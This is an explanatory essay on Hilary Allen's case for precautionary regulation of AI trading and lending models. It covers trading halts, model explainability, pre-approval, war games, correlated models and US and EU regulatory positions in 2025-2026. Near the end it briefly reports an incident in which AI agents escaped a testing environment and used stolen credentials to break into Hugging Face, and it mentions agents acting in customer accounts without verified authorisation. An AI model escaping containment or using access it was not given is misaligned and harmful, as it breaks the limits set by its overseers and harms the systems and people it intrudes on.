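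They suggest that central banks commit in advance to lend or buy when prices fall by a set amount. Programs that took the commitment into account would have no reason to bet on a deeper fall, and the central bank might never have to act. But firms may take more risk if they expect a rescue, or find ways to exploit the trigger.

Allen argues that a trading halt may come too late to make traders stop and think. On 6 May 2010, however, a halt came in time to stop the fall in the E-mini. A computer started it, so it did not depend on an official noticing the danger. During the five-second pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders but could not trade, and the market then reopened with an auction. Buyers returned, and prices recovered even though the mutual fund company's program kept selling until 2:51, as FOW reported.

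The pause did not protect individual shares, because the exchange's mechanism did not cover them. In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute halt across all American markets for any covered share that moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). A committee that advised the two regulators agreed that the five-second pause had worked well but warned that it might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Danielsson and Uthemann warn against treating an AI "kill switch" as equivalent to a trading halt. A halt briefly stops everyone's trading, whereas switching off one firm's system could leave its trades unfinished and the firm unable to operate.

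Fast trading can also help correct prices. In 2010 the E-mini took less than half an hour to regain nearly all it had lost, while the funds of August 2007 waited days for a rebound. The comparison is rough, because the 2007 funds had debts to reduce and the 2010 fall came largely from one sale. A trading halt gives buyers time to arrive but does not reduce anyone's debt, so the firm with assets of 98 and debt of 90 would still have to sell 18 when trading resumed, unless prices had recovered.

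## What supervisors can understand, and what Allen would have them do

A trading halt takes effect only once prices are moving sharply. Allen would rather have regulators examine the models before firms use them, but this will help only if regulators can understand the models.

### Predicting a model and explaining it

Allen takes from Tutt a distinction between predicting what a model will do and explaining afterwards what it did. This matters for supervision because a supervisor might work out exactly why a model sold a bond and still be unable to predict what it would do in a market panic. Allen worries most about unusual circumstances, because a model may then react very differently from a person.

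Lenders now have tools for explaining single decisions. One uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a result among the factors behind it. Suppose, in an example not taken from Allen, that a model estimates the chance of default at 10% for a typical borrower, 14% for one with a low income, 20% for one who has missed a payment and 34% for one with both problems. The last borrower's risk is 24 percentage points above the typical borrower's. The low income adds 4 points if counted first and 14 if counted second, an average of 9. The missed payment adds 10 or 20, an average of 15, and the two averages sum to 24.

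This shows a supervisor which factors influenced the model's output. It doesn't show that low income causes default, and Allen warned in 2020 that models find correlations without identifying causes. It also doesn't show how the model would assess the same borrower in a recession, or whether five other banks' models would make the same mistake.

Some of Allen's technical claims from 2020 are out of date. She wrote that nobody would be able to see how a machine learning model chooses and weighs its variables, which is too strong for a simple lending model like this one. It is closer to the truth for large language models, which can write out reasons for a decision, though those reasons may not be what produced it. In November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said that AI developers still struggled to make their models "explainable, and replicable", according to Reuters'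 *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026).

Allen's most outdated claim is that nobody could yet teach a model not to repeat a mistake. Developers can retrain a model on corrected examples or add a fixed rule that overrides it, but they still can't easily guarantee that the correction will work in new situations or leave the model's other decisions unchanged. Allen also expected algorithms to rely on statistical data points for the foreseeable future, while people make sense of markets through stories, but language models can now read the news and follow an argument.

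These newer models are harder to predict in one respect. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* that a language model can answer the same question differently at different times, whereas a traditional program always gives the same answer. They wrote as scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system.

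### Supervising a model that acts

Financial firms have used computer models for decades, but usually for advice that a person then acted on. If the result was bad, a supervisor could ask that person what she had considered. Allen argues that supervisors' experience will help them less once models act by themselves. Supervisors will have to judge whether directors with no technical training can oversee the models. It is already difficult to prove that a particular person intended or caused harm, and punishing anyone will become harder still. Supervisors will turn their attention to programmers and data scientists, whom they have little experience of dealing with and who may work for an outside supplier.

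Keeping a person in charge is only a partial remedy because of automation bias, and Allen thinks regulators are prone to it too. They might decide a model is too complicated to question and leave its developers to judge whether it complies with the rules. Her precedent is Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital from before the 2008 crisis that let the largest banks set their capital requirements with their own complex models.

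Michael Hsu, then acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, also thought the step from advice to action mattered. He spoke at a June 2024 conference held by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together American regulators. According to Brookings' *AI and financial stability: Mitigating risks, harnessing benefits* (2024), Hsu said that AI first supplies information for human decisions, then works as a co-pilot and finally acts as an agent. He said the risks of weak controls rise steeply as AI moves through these stages.

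### Why Allen would not wait

Allen favours a precautionary approach, in which regulators would presume that the benefits of precautionary rules outweigh the costs, even if no one can calculate the benefits. Firms would not have to prove that a model is safe.

Her first reason is the damage that crises do. She adds that a rescue can't undo all of it and may cause new problems. The long period of low interest rates after 2008, for example, encouraged investors to buy riskier assets. She also quotes the law professor Jeffrey Gordon, who argued that the rescue measures were necessary but created winners and losers in a way that no idea of what people deserve could justify, and so made populism more likely.

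New rules are also easier to introduce early. An established industry has more power to resist them, and regulators don't like to upset a market that people have come to rely on. Changing a system already in use is technically harder than influencing its design.

Allen argues that firms could not solve the problem alone even if they wanted to. A programmer can check her own code and data, but she can't see what other firms hold or how their models will react. Regulators can demand that information. A firm also has little reason to pay for making the whole system safer when most of the benefit goes to others. The argument for public oversight is strong because the danger in a fire sale comes largely from other firms' sales.

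The presumption doesn't settle how much precaution is enough. Allen accepts that this is partly a question of values, and that Americans are often thought to favour innovation over caution. Regulators may also never get a clear moment to decide. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to spread through finance "by stealth" even if the authorities prefer to go slowly, because it saves money and does particular tasks better.

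### Approval, tests and war games

Allen wants firms to get approval for financial algorithms before using them. The developer would have to give the regulator the relevant information, test the product under stress and consider its effects on the wider system. Allen expects some developers to simplify or abandon a product because they know they could not justify it. Regulators could also use the approval process to learn about new technology from the people building it. Her article leaves open how much a firm could change an approved model before it needed approval again, which matters a great deal for a model that keeps learning.

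Regulators could test an algorithm without reading its source code, by running it and watching what it does. They could also make the programmer of a rule-based algorithm explain which factors it considers and how it weighs them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission once sought access to high-frequency traders' code but gave up under pressure from the industry. Allen thinks such access might be of little use anyway. She cites an estimate by the scientist Samuel Arbesman that a program of only 1,000 lines can have more than a trillion trillion possible paths through it.

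Testing also has limits. If a model passes 300 randomly chosen tests, a regulator can be 95% confident only that it would fail fewer than about 1% of similar tests. If none of the tests resembles a crisis, the regulator learns almost nothing about how the model would behave in one.

For machine learning, Allen would begin with a general principle that models be as predictable and explainable as the technology allows. She would also have firms train them on imagined crises, since real ones are too rare. Most firms would need scenarios from the regulator. The largest could write their own, but they might choose convenient ones, so regulators should at least require records and explanations.

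Regulators could develop these scenarios through war games, in which several firms' algorithms take part in a simulated crisis. Unlike an ordinary stress test, a war game could show what happens when one model's sales change the prices that the other models respond to, and the models could then learn from the results.

War games could also measure how similar the models are, though Allen does not propose this. Suppose two models each sell in 30% of the scenarios. Both would sell in about 9% of scenarios if their decisions were unrelated, and in 30% if their decisions were identical. If both sell in 25%, the correlation between their decisions is about 0.76. With ten firms whose models were all this closely correlated, the standard deviation of the share of firms selling would be about 41 percentage points, compared with 14 for unrelated models.

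Allen herself points out that training every model on the same crisis scenarios could make them more alike. She answers that the war games should focus on how the algorithms affect one another, so that the scenario changes as they learn, and that regulators should keep updating the scenarios. If all the models learned to sell early, for instance, the next round would train them on the effects of everyone selling early.

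This would help models learn that a crowded exit is costly, but it might not make them behave differently from one another. The programs that Anand and colleagues trained together still made the same mistake, though in some conditions they chose differently when each got its own reading of the fund's strength. Regulators might therefore do better to give different firms different scenarios.

Allen expects some failures despite these measures, and wants firms to keep records that let investigators reconstruct them. Her options include a trail showing how the model reached its decision and a "black box recorder" that stores all the data the model received. She would adjust the requirements to the firm's size and activities, because compliance could be expensive. To replay a decision by a language model that can answer the same question in different ways, investigators would need the model's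 exact version and settings as well as the stored inputs.

For smart contracts, she suggests a built-in circuit breaker that lets an arbitrator or regulator pause them in an emergency. She would also favour ledgers run by identifiable people who can reverse a mistaken transaction.

At the 2024 conference Allen went further and said that some uses might need rules that "just say no", according to Brookings, because the stakes are too high to risk a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In 2020 she had cited guidance from Singapore's data protection commission that a firm should decide against using AI if the risk to society is too great. A legal ban would take that decision away from the firm. It would also demand less technical skill of supervisors than her other proposals, since they would only have to find out whether a firm was using the model, though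 it would be hard to choose what to ban.

### The main objections

The most obvious drawback of precaution is the loss of useful products, such as automated advice and lending that could serve people whom banks and human advisers neglect. Allen accepts that her proposals could delay or restrict such services. She replies that technology alone will not give everyone fair access to finance, and that governments can pursue that goal in other ways. Where goals conflict, she puts financial stability first because it benefits the most people. Her reply does little for a borrower who could get a loan from a new lender today and would instead have to wait for a government programme that may never come.

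Approval could also work against Allen's aim of reducing correlation. If approval is expensive, small developers may leave the market, and firms would have fewer models to choose from.

Another objection is that officials lack the skill to do what she asks. Allen agrees that agencies would need many more people who understand computing and data science, and that these people would be expensive to hire and might not fit easily into a staid institution. She thinks governments can fix the shortage with money. Her later opinion piece, *AI Is Transforming How We Bank*, called for reviving the Office of Financial Research, a US Treasury office created after the 2008 crisis, to help regulators keep up.

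More staff would not guarantee better judgement. At the 2024 conference, Aaron Klein of Brookings recalled that regulators in 2007 had called banks safer than ever because none were failing. He asked whether they might have responded differently with AI.

Regulators also cannot reach some developers, who may work abroad, for a technology company that no financial regulator supervises, or anonymously on a digital token. Allen would influence them through the banks. Regulators could, for example, require a bank to hold more capital against tokens that did not meet set standards, which would discourage it from buying them. Banks are such large customers that others might adopt the same standards. She admits that a widely traded asset could still cause trouble outside the regulated firms.

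Vern McKinley criticised Allen's 2022 book from the opposite political direction in *Could Fintech Crash the Economy*. He says the book opens with an imagined official report on a crisis in 2031. In the report, a subsidiary of the fictional HAL Bank builds a trading program that uses data from cryptoasset markets. The program goes wrong, and the government has to bail out the bank.

In his Cato Institute review, McKinley complains that Allen is comfortable with past government interventions but very uneasy about fintech. Allen notes that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) does not protect balances at Venmo, a mobile payment service, and worries that bad press could start a run. McKinley replies that Venmo is microscopic beside the banks that governments consider too big to fail.

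He is right about Venmo's size, and a run on one small payment company would probably not threaten the financial system. But this hardly weakens Allen's argument about algorithms. Her imagined crisis begins at a bank that is too big to fail, and similar models could be dangerous at large banks even if every fintech start-up stayed small. She also has reservations about rescues, and their limits and side effects are among her reasons for acting early.

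### Official positions in 2025 and 2026

European advisers now share many of Allen's concerns. Cecchetti and colleagues list eleven features of AI that could increase systemic risk, in order of importance. They rank the difficulty of monitoring AI first, the concentration of suppliers second, the use of similar models third, excessive trust fourth and speed fifth. AI's dependence on past data, which makes it struggle with rare events, is only ninth. The ranking is a judgement, but it suggests that Allen's concerns about opacity and similarity have proved better founded than her emphasis on speed.

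Their remedies are mostly adjustments to existing rules. They propose changes to capital and liquidity requirements, stronger circuit breakers, labels that tell customers when a financial product uses AI, and more staff and computing resources for supervisors. They also want AI providers and users to bear some of the risk they create. Approval of each algorithm before use is not one of their main proposals, and they warn against overreacting. But they think current rules, including the EU's AI Act, focus on protecting individuals and limiting firms' legal liability, and may not do enough about systemic risk.

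American bank regulators have moved more cautiously. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued new guidance (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve) on how banks should manage the risks of their models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the approach as risk-based. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the new guidance replaced guidance from 2011 and is meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

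The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself. The agencies say they excluded these models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. They add that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls on anything the guidance does not cover, according to *SR 26-2 lands*, a commentary by the software vendor Roval AI.

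The guidance still covers other machine learning models, including the kind of lending model Allen wrote about in 2020. However, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they will if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law, as KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026) explains. The agencies also said they would ask for public comment on generative and agentic AI. They were still planning to in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

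The agencies treat novelty as a reason to leave these models out for now, while Allen thinks regulators have the most influence when a technology is new. The agencies have a point, because detailed rules could become outdated as quickly as some of her own technical claims did. But a request for information would have taken little effort and could have started the conversation with developers that she wants.

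Barr gave a fuller account of the dangers seven months later in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026), a speech of 16 November that he said was his fourth in a year devoted entirely to AI. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he warned that traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data could react to news in the same way, and that a shared flaw could disrupt markets. This is very close to Allen's correlation by algorithm. Barr added that firms did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading.

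He described a more immediate problem at large banks, which had found AI agents trying to act in customers' accounts and had no way to verify that the customers had authorised them. Even authorised agents could speed up a bank run if they detected signs of trouble and moved deposits automatically. In that case the similar models would belong to the depositors, so a regulator who approved only the banks' models would miss them.

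The Federal Reserve published a financial stability report a few days before the speech, and 87% of the people surveyed for it named AI as an important risk to the financial system. But the worries Reuters reported from the survey were cyberattacks, the complicated financing of AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint. The survey is therefore weak evidence that people in finance share Allen's particular fear of similar models.

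On 24 September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general called on Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately, naming the financial system among the things at risk. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts their appeal with the banking agencies' decision to leave agentic AI out of their guidance. The attorneys general were responding to incidents in which AI companies' agents had reached the open internet and acted unlawfully. In one, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models.

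Their letter asks for federal oversight of safety testing, government-led responses to incidents with public findings, and safety decisions free from the pressure to maximise profit, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). It also asks for international cooperation on the pace of AI development and for states to keep their power to regulate. Testing before release would fit Allen's approach. But the demands mainly concern AI developers, and a model that passed every safety test could still lead fifty banks to sell the same bond at once.
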